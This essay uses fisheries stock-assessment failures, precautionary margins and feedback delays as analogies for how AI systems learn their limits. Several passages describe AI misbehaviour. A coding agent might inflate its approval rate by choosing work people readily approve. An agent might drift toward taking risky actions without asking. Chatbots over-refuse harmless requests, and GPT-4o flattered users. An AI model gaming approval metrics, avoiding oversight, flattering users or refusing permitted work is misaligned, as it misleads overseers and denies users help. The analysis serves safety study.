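The role of natural deaths is harder to determine. Suppose surveys show that 1,000 fish have become 370 a year later, so F and M add up to about 1. If M stayed at 0.2, then F was 0.8 and crews must have caught about 510 fish. If the cold had raised M to 0.6, then F was 0.4 and they caught about 250. A reported catch of 250 seems to point to the cold, but it would also fit a fleet that caught 510 and reported only half. Harris's panel listed misreporting and discarded fish among the known faults in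 the data, so neither explanation is easy to rule out.

Still, there is strong evidence that fishing caused the collapses. Fishing mortality was very high before cod stocks collapsed across the North Atlantic, and it kept rising as the populations shrank. The surviving adults could still produce many young, so a failure to breed at low numbers does not explain the losses. Cold water may have reduced how much fishing northern cod could withstand, but a fishing mortality rate of 0.45 would probably have been too high in warm years as well.

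### Are assessments generally too optimistic?

Northern cod is a famous case because it went so badly, so it cannot show how common such errors are. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) looked for such errors in 986 assessments of 230 stocks. The paper compared each older assessment's estimate of biomass in its final year, the figure of most interest to managers at the time, with the estimate for the same year in the stock's most recent assessment. It measured biomass as a share of the stock's highest estimated level, and classed a stock as overfished below 40 per cent and collapsed below 10 per cent.

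Judged by the latest assessments, the older figures were 11.5 per cent too high on average. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. In 17 per cent of the older assessments, the figure was more than one and a half times the later one, and in 8.5 per cent it was more than double.

The error was largest for the stocks in the worst condition. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimate for a stock on the threshold of collapse fell by half, while the estimate for stocks in good condition rose by 23 per cent. Estimates also tended to be too high for stocks with low commercial value, warming waters or short records. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than earlier ones.

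In overfished stocks, most of the overestimate was in the final years of each assessment, which can make a flat trend look like a recovery. When scientists add more data, the apparent recovery disappears from those years and often reappears in the newest ones. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. A manager who sees one is likely to overestimate the stock and wrongly believe that the present catch is letting it grow.

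The latest assessments show that 13 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, but if they are as biased as the older ones, the true number is 24. The older assessments overestimated biomass by an average of 9.8 per cent when it is measured in tonnes, without dividing by the highest level. American managers usually apply a buffer of 12 per cent to a well-studied west-coast stock at a P* of 0.40. That buffer would do little more than cancel the average error, leaving almost nothing for ordinary uncertainty.

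Some of the bias may come from how institutions treat bad news. Satterthwaite reports that when west-coast managers first considered a quicker type of assessment that needs less data, one suggestion was to accept favourable results but not to use the method to declare a stock overfished. In 2022, representatives of commercial and recreational fishing held 54 of the 72 appointed seats on the US regional councils. Satterthwaite acknowledges that this does not prove the councils favour optimistic assessments, but he thinks it reasonable to expect that they do.

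### Objections to the 230-stock comparison

Other fisheries scientists objected as soon as the paper appeared. In a press report that Saving Seafood (2024) republished, Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth called the findings "invalid", partly because the latest assessment may be just as wrong as the earlier ones. Ray Hilborn said that many managers already use past estimates to correct for a tendency to count too high or too low. He also argued that the larger problem is that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment.

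Scientists in many places routinely run the check that Hilborn describes. They remove the latest year of data, rerun the model, and repeat this for several years back. If the estimates for each final year always fall when scientists add the later data back, the assessment has a retrospective pattern. The usual measure, Mohn's rho, is the average of (earlier estimate − later estimate) / later estimate. A rho of 0.2 means that final-year estimates have been 20 per cent too high on average, and scientists can divide the newest one by 1.2 to compensate. This test normally uses the same model throughout, but Edgar and colleagues compared published assessments, so their results also include the effects of changes in model and method.

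Edgar and colleagues defend their benchmark, the latest assessment, by arguing that it draws on the longest record and the most knowledge. Cadrin's objection weakens some of their results more than others. If the errors in the latest assessments are random, they should cancel out in the average over all 230 stocks, so the 11.5 per cent figure mostly holds. It would be misleading only if the latest assessments had become too pessimistic.

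The contrast between overfished and healthy stocks is more open to doubt, because the latest assessments are also used to decide which stocks count as overfished. As an extreme example, suppose every stock is really at 40 per cent of its highest level, and all assessments are unbiased with a σ of 0.36, the figure that Ralston and colleagues measured. The stocks that the latest assessment puts below 40 per cent are the ones it has underestimated, so their older estimates will look about a third too high. Real stocks differ widely in condition, which makes the effect smaller. Edgar and colleagues got almost the same result when they used each stock's status from five years earlier, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a single assessment can underestimate a stock in both years. Chance probably explains part of the contrast but is unlikely to explain a doubling.

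The 230 stocks are also among the best documented in the world. The comparison is not direct evidence about stocks with poorer data, but there is little reason to expect their assessments to be more accurate.

### A collapse that fishing did not cause

A harvest control rule limits fishing but not other causes of death. Snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, were surveyed regularly and managed under a working rule, and boats could keep only males above a minimum size. *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (Szuwalski et al., 2023) reports that more than 10 billion of the crabs disappeared after 2018, leaving the stock at a record low in 2021, and links the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Crabs need more food in warmer water, and these had crowded into a smaller area and were in poor condition, so starvation probably killed many of them.

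Managers cut the quota by almost 90 per cent for the 2021–22 season and closed the fishery for the first time the following season. But the pandemic had prevented the 2020 survey, and most of the crabs were already dead by the time anyone measured the loss. They had not died from fishing, so no quota could have saved them.

Fishing less before a shock can still leave more fish afterwards. Suppose a heatwave kills 60 per cent of the stock from the earlier examples, which would be 1,000 tonnes if unfished. If the fleet has been fishing at FMSY, the stock falls from 500 tonnes to 200, the point at which the example rule closes the fishery. If the fleet has been fishing at half that rate, the stock falls from 750 tonnes to 300, and some fishing can continue while it rebuilds. Even with no fishing, the stock would fall to 400 tonnes.

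Sudden changes of this general kind may be common. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* measures a stock's productivity, S, in year t as

S(t) = B(t+1) − B(t) + C(t)

which is the surplus from Schaefer's model, calculated from estimates of the stock and its catch. If a stock falls from 500 tonnes to 400 while the fleet takes 100, its productivity that year is zero. The measure can show when a stock is declining because it produces less, and not only because the fleet takes more. As the title states, such drops often come before a collapse. They do not always have an outside cause, though, since overfishing also lowers productivity once few adults remain. The biomass figures come from assessment models too, which can smooth over a sudden change.

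### Four failures and their possible forms in AI systems

The collapses of these stocks involved a misleading indicator, a biased estimate, an ignored rule and an outside shock. Each could plausibly have a counterpart in an AI system that learns its limits during use. The counterparts below are inferences from the fisheries record, not findings about AI.

Commercial catch rates misled scientists partly because crews chose where to fish. A coding agent's approval rate could mislead its developers in the same way if the agent comes to choose work that people readily approve. Cursor's retrained code-completion model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Selection could explain almost all of that increase. If users would have rejected every omitted suggestion, leaving them out would raise the acceptance rate by 27 per cent without any improvement in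 the rest. This was a benefit for Cursor because users saw fewer bad suggestions. But a coding agent's approval rate could rise in the same way while its judgement on difficult tasks stayed poor or got worse, which would make the rate a misleading measure of safety. Developers would need something like the research survey, such as a sample of tasks that the agent has no part in choosing.

An estimate can also be biased when the people who correct it notice errors in only one direction. Users will complain when an agent interrupts them needlessly, but seldom when it takes a risky action without asking and does no visible harm. An agent that learns from those complaints would drift towards asking less. Phantom recoveries could also occur. If people find half of an agent's serious bugs within a month and the rest over the following year, the newest version will always seem to have about half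 the bugs it really has. Developers could check for this as fisheries scientists do, by recording each version's estimated failure rate at release and comparing it with the estimate for the same version a year later.

Better estimates do not help when the people in charge disregard them. Canada already had the revised figures when it set the 1989 quota. An AI company could be in a similar position if customers had already arranged their work around an agent when tests showed that it should lose permission to release code on its own. Software can enforce a limit more reliably than a fisheries officer, but whoever controls the limit can still raise it. The pressure to do so would probably grow with the number of customers who depend on the agent, much as pressure for a high quota grows with the size of the fleet.

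A limit can also move without any change in the agent's behaviour. A folder that was safe to clear last month may now hold the only copy of someone's data, or a software update may change what a familiar command does. Past approvals would then reflect conditions that no longer exist. Staying well back from the limit would reduce the damage, as light fishing does in the heatwave example. But the agent's own record would not show the change, so someone would also have to monitor the agent's surroundings.

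## What does too much caution cost?

Light fishing leaves a stock better able to survive a heatwave or a bad estimate, but the fleet gives up some catch in return. Schaefer's equation gives the price. Suppose managers hold fishing mortality at a fraction x of FMSY, so F = x × r/2. The stock settles where the catch, F × B, equals the surplus, rB(1 − B/K). Dividing both by B gives F = r(1 − B/K), and solving for B gives

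B = (2 − x) × K/2 = (2 − x) × BMSY

Multiplying this by F gives the yearly catch:

C = x(2 − x) × MSY

The share of MSY lost is 1 − x(2 − x), which is the same as (1 − x)².

| Fishing rate (share of FMSY) | Catch (share of MSY) | Biomass (share of BMSY) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 94% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 125% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 150% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 175% |

Fishing at three quarters of FMSY reduces the catch by 6 per cent and leaves 25 per cent more fish than fishing at FMSY. Going down to half of FMSY reduces the catch by another 19 per cent of MSY, and going down to a quarter reduces it by a further 31 per cent of MSY. A small margin reduces the catch only slightly because the fish left behind keep growing and breeding, so the fleet takes a smaller share of a larger stock.

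Fishing a quarter above FMSY gives the same catch as fishing a quarter below it, but from a stock 40 per cent smaller. Managers who don't know which side of the peak they are on therefore have good reason to err on the low side. The fleet may even earn more by fishing less. Suppose fuel and other costs that rise with fishing effort take half of revenue at FMSY. At three quarters of FMSY, revenue falls by 6 per cent and those costs by 25 per cent, so profit rises by an eighth.

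These are long-run figures, and the loss is larger at first. If managers of the 1,000-tonne stock have allowed fishing at FMSY and then cut the rate by a quarter, the catch drops at once from 100 tonnes to 75. It recovers to about 87 tonnes after five years and 92 after ten, but a boat owner with a loan to repay may go out of business before then.

Once the stock has adjusted, the buffers that American managers use reduce the catch only slightly. Cutting the permitted fishing rate by 12 per cent lowers the catch by 1.4 per cent. Cutting it by 45 per cent, the reduction for a 5 per cent risk when σ is 0.36, lowers the catch by about 20 per cent.

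Making a fixed quota safe means giving up more catch, because the quota does not rise when the stock grows. The Ministry of Fisheries' *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand's Harvest Strategy Standard* (2007) recommend setting a constant quota at two thirds of the MSY from a simple model, since natural swings in the stock would make the full amount unsafe. This permanently gives up a third of the catch, most of which managers can recover if they are able to adjust the quota as the stock changes.

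### Fishing at 75 per cent of FMSY

American government scientists proposed a margin of this kind as a national default. In *Technical Guidance On the Use of Precautionary Approaches to Implementing National Standard 1*, Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues (1998) recommended a target fishing rate 25 per cent below the limit for stocks without a more specific analysis. They expected this rate to yield around 95 per cent of MSY and keep the stock at around 130 per cent of BMSY.

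Real stocks contain fish of many ages, which Schaefer's equation ignores. The New Zealand guidelines report a test of the 75 per cent target in 600 combinations of models and settings that include age. The settings varied how fast fish grow and die, when they mature, and how well a small stock replaces itself. In every combination, the catch was between 94 and 98 per cent of MSY and the biomass was between 125 and 131 per cent of BMSY. Schaefer's figures are at the lower end of both ranges, so the finding that a moderate margin reduces the catch only slightly does not depend on his equation.

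But these models have no random variation, and they assume that managers know FMSY. Restrepo and colleagues warn that the margin may not prevent overfishing in every stock. Under the buffer formula, a 25 per cent cut leaves a 21 per cent chance of exceeding the true limit when σ is 0.36, and a 39 per cent chance when σ is 1.0. A flat percentage is easy to apply, but it gives the least protection to the stocks scientists know least about.

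Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, argued that fisheries need only come near MSY. He defined a pretty good yield as at least 80 per cent of MSY and found that stocks generally provide it when they are between 20 and 50 per cent of their unfished size. In Schaefer's model the range is 28 to 72 per cent. Hilborn's range is lower because in most real stocks the young survive much better when there are few adults, so yield peaks at a smaller stock size. He concluded that keeping a stock at half its unfished size sacrifices little yield. But the bottom of his range, 20 per cent, is also the level at which the harvest rule in the earlier example closes the fishery, so a good catch is poor evidence that a stock is safe.

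### Catch lost to underfishing

Hilborn explains elsewhere that any fishing rate below FMSY is technically underfishing, because the long-term catch is smaller than it could be. In *Global status of groundfish stocks*, Hilborn, Hively and colleagues (2021) estimated the loss for cod, pollock, hake, flatfish, rockfish and their relatives. They used a yield curve almost identical to Schaefer's to estimate the long-run catch from each of 237 stocks at its latest fishing rate. Current rates would produce 76 per cent of the potential catch. The other 24 per cent is 2.9 million tonnes a year, worth about 2.4 billion dollars.

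| State of the stocks | Number of stocks | Loss as a share of their MSY | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fished at more than 1.5 times FMSY | 26 | 88% | 11% |
| Fished at 1 to 1.5 times FMSY | 42 | 5% | 4% |
| Fished below FMSY, biomass above BMSY | 120 | 31% | 67% |
| Fished below FMSY, biomass below BMSY | 49 | 17% | 18% |

Heavy overfishing destroys most of a stock's potential yield, but few of these stocks are still heavily overfished. In total, underfishing healthy stocks loses more than four times as much yield as overfishing does. On Schaefer's curve, a 31 per cent loss corresponds to fishing at about 44 per cent of FMSY, a much larger margin than the American default.

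This does not make underfishing the bigger problem worldwide. Groundfish are about 12 per cent of the marine catch and come mostly from countries that assess their stocks regularly, while FAO still counts more than a third of the world's stocks as overfished. Excessive caution also doesn't account for all the lost catch. Hilborn and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other reasons to leave fish in the sea, and some species may sell for too little to be worth catching. The loss is also easier to reverse than the loss from overfishing. If managers find they have been too careful with a healthy stock, they can raise the quota the next year because the fish are still there.

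### Rockfish on the US west coast

Many species of groundfish live together, so a limit on one can reduce the catch of others. According to *Targeting Abundant Fish Stocks while Avoiding Overfished Species*, the groundfish fishery on the US west coast includes more than 90 species. Managers once set harvest rates to suit the abundant ones, but those rates were too high for species that grow slowly and mature late, as many rockfish do.

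The US government declared the fishery a federal disaster in 2000. *The outcomes of integrating biological interactions into rebuilding plans depend on prey specialization* reports that ten species came under rebuilding plans and that managers closed large areas between California and Washington to protect them. Boats also had to stay within low catch limits for these species wherever they fished.

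A limit on one species can also restrict how much a fleet catches of others. Suppose a fleet has a quota of 2,000 tonnes of fish from healthy stocks, and it catches one tonne of a protected rockfish for every 100 tonnes of those fish. If the rockfish limit is five tonnes, the fleet must stop at 500 tonnes, leaving three quarters of its quota uncaught. If the crews can halve the rate at which they catch rockfish by changing their nets or avoiding certain places, they can land 1,000 tonnes under the same limit.

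Since the mid-2000s, fleets have fished the world's assessed rockfish and their relatives at only about a third of the MSY rate on average. On Schaefer's curve, fishing at that rate gives up 44 per cent of the potential catch. Hilborn and colleagues attribute the steep fall in groundfish fishing off California to the rebuilding requirements. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* found that more than 70 per cent of assessed groundfish stocks along the continent's west coast were above their target biomass. Managers were limiting the catch of some of these stocks because they were caught in the same nets as rebuilding ones.

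The caution did help, since two decades later only yelloweye rockfish was still under a rebuilding plan. But it may also have limited rockfish recovery, because boats largely left lingcod alone in the closed areas, and lingcod, a productive species, eat young rockfish. In one model, rockfish recovered to a higher level if boats caught lingcod inside the closures, as long as they took few rockfish.

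### Zero quotas for cod

A limit can also be so tight that governments refuse to apply it. ICES advised zero catch in 2026 for Northern Shelf cod, which live in the North Sea and adjacent waters. The stock has three parts, which mix. Fry Magazine's *ICES recommends zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026* explains that the southern part is so depleted that any catch would take it below critical limits. ICES could not measure how much the parts overlap, so it advised zero catch for all three.

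Without that precaution, ICES would have allowed 12,280 tonnes from the two healthier parts, according to the official record of the negotiations in the Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*. The three governments set a quota of 14,034 tonnes, above even that less cautious figure, and described it as following the ICES scenarios for fishing the healthier parts at FMSY. The quota was still 44 per cent lower than in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea*.

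Fishers call cod a choke species. Boats that fish for haddock or whiting also catch cod, so if they strictly obeyed a zero cod quota, they would have to stop fishing altogether. The Shetland Fishermen's Association called the prospect "fleet-ending madness". In *ICES issues zero-catch cod advice* (2025), Mike Park of the Scottish White Fish Producers' Association described ICES as "fast losing any credibility". If ministers and fishers come to think the advice is impossible to follow, it may restrain them less than a low quota they would accept.

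The governments also extended seasonal closures on spawning grounds and limited the catch in the central and southern North Sea to 250 tonnes for British boats and 1,500 tonnes for EU boats. Narrower measures like these put more of the burden on fishing that endangers the weakest part of the stock, but they work only if managers know roughly where those fish are.

In October 2026 ICES again advised a zero catch, this time for cod across the North Sea, Irish Sea, Celtic Sea and English Channel in 2027. Cahill (2026) reports in *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters* that the spawning stock in the western Channel and southern Celtic Sea may be as small as 133 tonnes. In the same week, 29 scientists urged the British government to follow the advice. Strong (2026) describes their letter in *Scientists press UK on fishing quotas*. In it they point out that more than half of stocks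 have had catch limits above the advice every year since 2020, and that Celtic Sea cod has declined by 99 per cent in little more than a decade.

There is evidence that exceeding the cod advice to protect the rest of a mixed fishery can fail to protect it. In Cahill's *Ministers accused of 'choosing' to run down Britain's fish stocks* (2026), Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation says that after warnings about Celtic Sea cod in 2018, boats kept fishing to protect the whiting quotas, then governments sacrificed whiting to protect haddock, and haddock collapsed too. Mike Cohen, who heads a federation of fishermen's organisations, replied that the charity "misrepresents a complex picture" and pointed to climate change. Warming may well be part of the cause. ICES accepts that fishing is probably not the only problem, but notes that it is the only one managers can control.

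Choke species also cannot explain all the excess, although it is plausible that a tight limit undoes itself for cod. Mackerel limits have exceeded the advice in 23 of the past 29 years, and most mackerel boats target dense shoals with little else in them, so governments had no mixed fishery to keep open.

One compromise is a small bycatch quota, which covers cod that boats cannot avoid catching. The Brussels Times' *Baltic cod faces 88% by-catch cut under stricter EU fishing rules* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed such quotas for the Baltic in 2027, with an 88 per cent cut for western cod. The 29 scientists want governments to use these quotas less. A bycatch quota makes sense where the stock can grow despite it, but with 133 tonnes of spawning fish left, even a small quota could be too large.

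### Excessive caution in AI systems

For an AI system that learns by acting, the closest equivalent to lost catch is cumulative regret. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing the system with the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, that stays within the safety limit. The regret in each round of learning is what that policy would earn minus what the system earned. Cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds, and it measures how much is lost by learning safely. Wendl and colleagues point out that some earlier methods guarantee safety during learning and a good final policy, but allow arbitrarily poor performance until the system reaches that policy.

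The SOOPER method starts with a cautious policy that serves as a safe fallback. Before each action, the system makes a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the fallback. If that forecast plus the harm already caused stays within a set limit, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty, much like a fishery's buffer, which shrinks as the data improve and so gives the system more room to act.

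The system practises in a simulation learned from its own data. A practice run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the system gets credit only for a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. This rewards it for finding safe actions that do better. In standard simulated tests, SOOPER was safer and more productive than the methods Wendl and colleagues compared it with, and it also worked on a real robot. Earlier methods therefore lost some productivity to caution unnecessarily. The guarantee depends on having a fallback that is safe.

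Caution leads chatbots to refuse some harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. On one setting it refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A stricter setting raises those rates to 99 per cent and 5 per cent. It stops 40 more harmful requests but refuses about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. That is too many if the harmful requests are for insults, but probably acceptable if they are for help with a biological weapon. A developer who uses the same setting for both will be too strict about insults or too lenient about weapons.

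Users might respond to excessive caution much as ministers respond to a zero quota. A developer who tires of approving a coding agent's actions may turn off all the approvals, including the few that matter. Michael and Roesner's comparison shows that coding products often force this kind of choice, but it doesn't show how many developers turn approvals off.

### Is the payoff near an AI system's limit flat?

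Fishing 25 per cent below FMSY reduces yield so little because yield follows a smooth curve that is almost level near its peak at FMSY. Some AI systems may have payoffs like this. Cursor's retrained code-completion model lost little by making a fifth fewer suggestions, because its acceptance rate rose enough that users accepted about as many as before.

In other cases the payoff keeps rising until the harm begins. A racing car's tyres grip in a given bend only up to a certain speed. A driver who stays 10 per cent below that speed takes 11 per cent longer to get through the bend, and one who stays 25 per cent below it takes a third longer. Refusing harmless requests is similar, because a refused request brings no later benefit, whereas a fish left in the sea adds to next year's catch. If the requests are all equally useful, refusing 5 per cent of them loses 5 per cent of their value.

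The loss can be even greater for an agent that works through many steps. If each task has 20 harmless steps and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of refusing each one, it fails to finish 18 per cent of its tasks.

| Share of activity given up | Loss in a fishery | Loss on separate requests | Loss on 20-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 88% |

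The last column assumes that refusals are independent and that each one ends the task. An agent that can find another route or ask a person would lose less.

A simple model shows how the best level of activity differs between flat and steep payoffs. A system sets its activity at a fraction m of its estimated limit, and σ is 0.36. If it stays below the true limit, its payoff is m(2 − m) when the payoff curve is flat near the limit, as in a fishery, or m when the curve is steep. If it crosses the true limit, it gets no payoff and suffers a harm, measured in multiples of the payoff at the estimated limit. The table gives the value of m with the highest average result.

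| Harm from crossing | Best m, flat payoff | Average result | Best m, steep payoff | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The best margin is about the same for both payoffs, but it reduces the result much more when the payoff is steep. A steep payoff is therefore a strong reason to estimate a dangerous limit better, but only a weak reason to run closer to it. With a harm of 10, halving σ to 0.18 raises the best result for a steep payoff from 0.34 to 0.58, which equals the best result for a flat payoff before σ was halved. A steep payoff is also a reason to apply the margin only to actions that could do serious harm, as fishery managers do when they close a spawning ground and leave the rest of the sea open.

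A steep payoff also makes it more tempting to raise the limit. A fleet that fishes 10 per cent above FMSY catches 10 per cent more in the first year, but the gain disappears as the stock shrinks. An AI system with a steep payoff would keep the whole gain for as long as it stayed below the true limit, so its developers would see no reason in its results to stop raising the limit until it had crossed the true one.

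## What does delayed feedback do to a rule?

People often learn that they have crossed a limit only some time after crossing it. The feedback delay is the time between an action and when someone has seen its effect on safety and acted on it. This includes the time people take to observe the effect, assess it and decide what to do, and the time the system takes to respond to the decision.

### How long each part takes

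Sylvia (2015), in *Effects of Assessment Frequency and Data-Management Lag on Fishery Management Performance*, traces the steps from data collection to regulation in American fisheries. After the catch and survey data come in, staff enter and check them and work out the ages of the sampled fish. Updating an existing assessment takes weeks or months. Peer review can add two or three months, and public comment and rule-making can add a year or more. In most US regions, up to three years can pass between collecting the data and changing the regulations. The North Pacific council has cut this to one year for most of its fisheries, partly by setting limits two years ahead so that the public can comment the year before a limit takes effect.

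Reluctance and disagreement can add far more delay. Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012), in *How long can fisheries management delay action*, collected examples of managers being slow to follow advice. Several stocks of orange roughy off south-east Australia collapsed during a five-to-seven-year debate over how much fishing the species could bear. At Lake IJsselmeer in the Netherlands, managers put off cuts for 15 to 25 years to spare fishers a short-term loss. Calls for more research can also delay action. According to *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management*, people disputed the scientific advice in the 1960s and repeatedly asked for better science, which "served only to delay decision-making".

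Companies that run AI systems can act much faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline for a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. They changed its standing instructions late that night, started restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later.

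| Part of the delay | American fishery | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and assess | Months, or longer with a new method | About two days |
| Decide | Often a year or more | Less than a day |
| Respond | Years for a depleted stock to regrow | About a day for the full rollback |

Some feedback on AI systems is slower. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. If a bug took a month to surface, the company could have released 144 newer versions by then, all without a fix for it.

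### The mathematics of a late quota

Suppose managers of the 1,000-tonne stock set the quota at F times the biomass, but their figure for the biomass is τ years old. Schaefer's equation becomes

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − F × B(t − τ)

where B(t − τ) is the biomass τ years ago. Here τ covers the time to observe, assess and decide. The rest of the equation describes how the stock responds.

At equilibrium the biomass is constant, so old figures are as good as new ones and the delay makes no difference. The stock settles at B* = K(1 − F/r), as before. The delay matters when something disturbs the stock. Let x be its distance from equilibrium, B − B*. For small disturbances, a straight line can stand in for the surplus curve. Its slope at B* is r(1 − 2B*/K), which equals −(r − 2F), so

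x′ = −(r − 2F)x − F × x(t − τ)

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The first term is the stock's own correction. When F is below FMSY, a stock that falls below equilibrium produces a larger surplus, which pushes it back up. The second term is the correction from the quota, which arrives τ years late. At FMSY, which is r/2, the first term vanishes because the stock is at the flat top of the parabola. Only the late quota can then bring it back.

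Trying solutions of the form x = e^(λt) gives

λ + (r − 2F) + F × e^(−λτ) = 0

If the equation for λ has a real solution, the stock can return to equilibrium without passing it. When the delay is too long for a real solution, the stock overshoots and swings back. If the delay is longer still, each swing is larger than the last. At FMSY, the stock starts to overshoot when Fτ exceeds 1/e (0.37), and the swings start to grow when Fτ exceeds π/2 (1.57). With r = 0.4 and F = 0.2 per year, these thresholds correspond to delays of 1.8 and 7.9 years.

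For other fishing rates, the point at which the swings start to grow comes from setting λ = iω, which describes a swing of constant size:

ω = √(F² − (r − 2F)²)

τ = arccos(−(r − 2F)/F) ÷ ω

If r − 2F is at least F, no such ω exists and the swings die out whatever the delay. This condition holds when F is at most r/3, which is two thirds of FMSY.

| Fishing rate (share of FMSY) | Stock overshoots if the delay exceeds | Swings grow if the delay exceeds | Long-run catch lost |
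|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 1.8 years | 5.1 years | 6% |
| 100% | 1.8 years | 7.9 years | 0% |
| 75% | 2.0 years | 20.6 years | 6% |
| 67% | 2.1 years | never | 11% |

Keeping a margin below FMSY has little effect on when overshooting begins, but it greatly affects whether the swings die out. The share of the catch lost is the same in the first and third rows, yet the stock fished more lightly can tolerate four times the delay.

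A short delay causes only a mild overshoot. Suppose a disturbance leaves the stock 100 tonnes below equilibrium at FMSY. In the linear model, the recovering stock overshoots equilibrium by about 12 tonnes with a three-year delay, 70 tonnes with a six-year delay, and 110 tonnes with an eight-year delay. The longer delays cause larger overshoots because the quota stays low for years after the stock has recovered. Managers then raise the quota just as the stock is about to shrink again.

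At a given share of FMSY, doubling the stock's growth rate r halves every delay in the table.

### Where the linear model fails

A straight line fits the surplus curve only near equilibrium, so a rule can be stable in the linear model even though a large shock would destroy the stock. Suppose disease kills 40 per cent of the stock while the fleet is fishing at FMSY. The biomass falls from 500 tonnes to 300, where the surplus is 84 tonnes a year, but the quota stays at 100 until the managers learn of the loss. If the quota never changed, the fish would be gone in seven and a half years.

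With a five-year delay, the cuts come just in time, and the stock falls to about 163 tonnes before recovering. With a six-year delay, the stock disappears in about the tenth year, although any delay below 7.9 years is stable in the linear model. When the first cut arrives, only 115 tonnes of fish are left, and their surplus is smaller than the reduced quota.

The same disease does much less damage if the fleet has been fishing at three quarters of FMSY. The stock falls from 625 tonnes to 375, where the surplus equals the old quota of 94 tonnes, so the stock holds steady until the managers learn of the loss and cut the quota. A slightly larger loss would start a slow decline. The extra fish matter more than the stability of the rule when shocks are large.

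The equation also treats all fish alike, although young fish need time to grow before they join the stock. In Sylvia's simulations, they join at age three in a species like summer flounder and at age five in one like spiny dogfish. The equation also leaves out the slope of a hockey-stick rule. In the earlier example rule, when the biomass estimate is 300 tonnes, each one-tonne change in the estimate changes the quota by 0.4 tonnes, twice as much as under a constant fishing rate of 0.2. A stronger response protects a depleted stock sooner, but it can widen the swings when the estimate is old.

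### Simulations of late action

Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated a range of depleted stocks whose managers acted after different delays. The longer the managers waited, the larger and longer the cuts to the catch had to be. Prompt action gave a faster recovery and a larger total catch. Delay led to collapse most often when the stock bred less well at low numbers (depensation), or when the fleet was taking juveniles and catchability rose unnoticed as fish became scarce.

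Brown and colleagues asked how long managers could wait to cut the catch when the environment was also changing. They used Schaefer's equation in yearly steps, with r starting at 0.5 and varying at random from year to year, and set catches by a hockey-stick rule with some error in the biomass estimates. They ran 5,000 simulations of 50 years for each delay from 0 to 15 years. Managers in the model raised the catch as soon as the advice allowed it, but lowered it only after the advice had stayed below the current catch for the whole delay. A stock counted as collapsed if it fell below 5 per cent of its carrying capacity.

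When r fell by half over the 50 years, delays of more than five years raised the risk of collapse. Shorter delays had little effect on the total catch, but a 15-year delay reduced it by 40 per cent on average. When r rose by half, even a 15-year delay reduced the catch by only 5 per cent.

Fast-growing stocks collapsed more often than slow-growing ones over the same period, as expected from the linear model. But the difference mostly disappeared when Brown and colleagues ran each simulation for the same number of generations instead of years. A fast-growing stock goes through more generations during a delay of a given length.

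The actual delay in this model can be longer than its stated length, because one high estimate is enough to raise the catch and restart the count. Suppose the advice is proportional to the estimated biomass, a 20 per cent cut is needed, and σ is 0.2. Each year, the estimate has a 13 per cent chance of being high enough to make the cut look unnecessary. Over five years, the chance of at least one such estimate is about even. Real managers who wait for several bad years in a row before acting would face the same problem.

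When a delay is unavoidable, Brown and colleagues found that lowering the maximum catch was the most reliable protection. To keep the risk of collapse at 5 per cent with falling growth, managers had to give up less than 5 per cent of the total catch if the delay was under five years, but about 15 per cent if it was long. Updating the estimate of r every year reduced the loss under a long delay to about 10 per cent. Raising the biomass at which the fishery closes hardly helped, because managers learn too late that the stock has fallen that far.

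Delays from routine paperwork do less harm than these long delays. Sylvia ran 1,000 simulations of 50 years of fishing under the Mid-Atlantic council's rule, with assessments every one to ten years and lags of one to three years. With good data, each extra year of lag reduced the average catch by 1 or 2 per cent. With poor data, the loss was 4 or 5 per cent.

How often scientists assess a stock also affects the age of the data behind a quota. With good data, assessing every year with a three-year lag gave about the same catch as assessing every five years with a one-year lag. In both cases, the data are three years old on average. The two delays add up. For the simulated flounder with good data, assessing every ten years with a three-year lag gave a catch 28 per cent smaller than assessing every year with a one-year lag.

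Although these simulations use different models, their results agree that a delay of a year or two is usually tolerable and that a decade often is not. None of them is independent evidence that late action destroyed a particular fishery.

### The capacity ratchet

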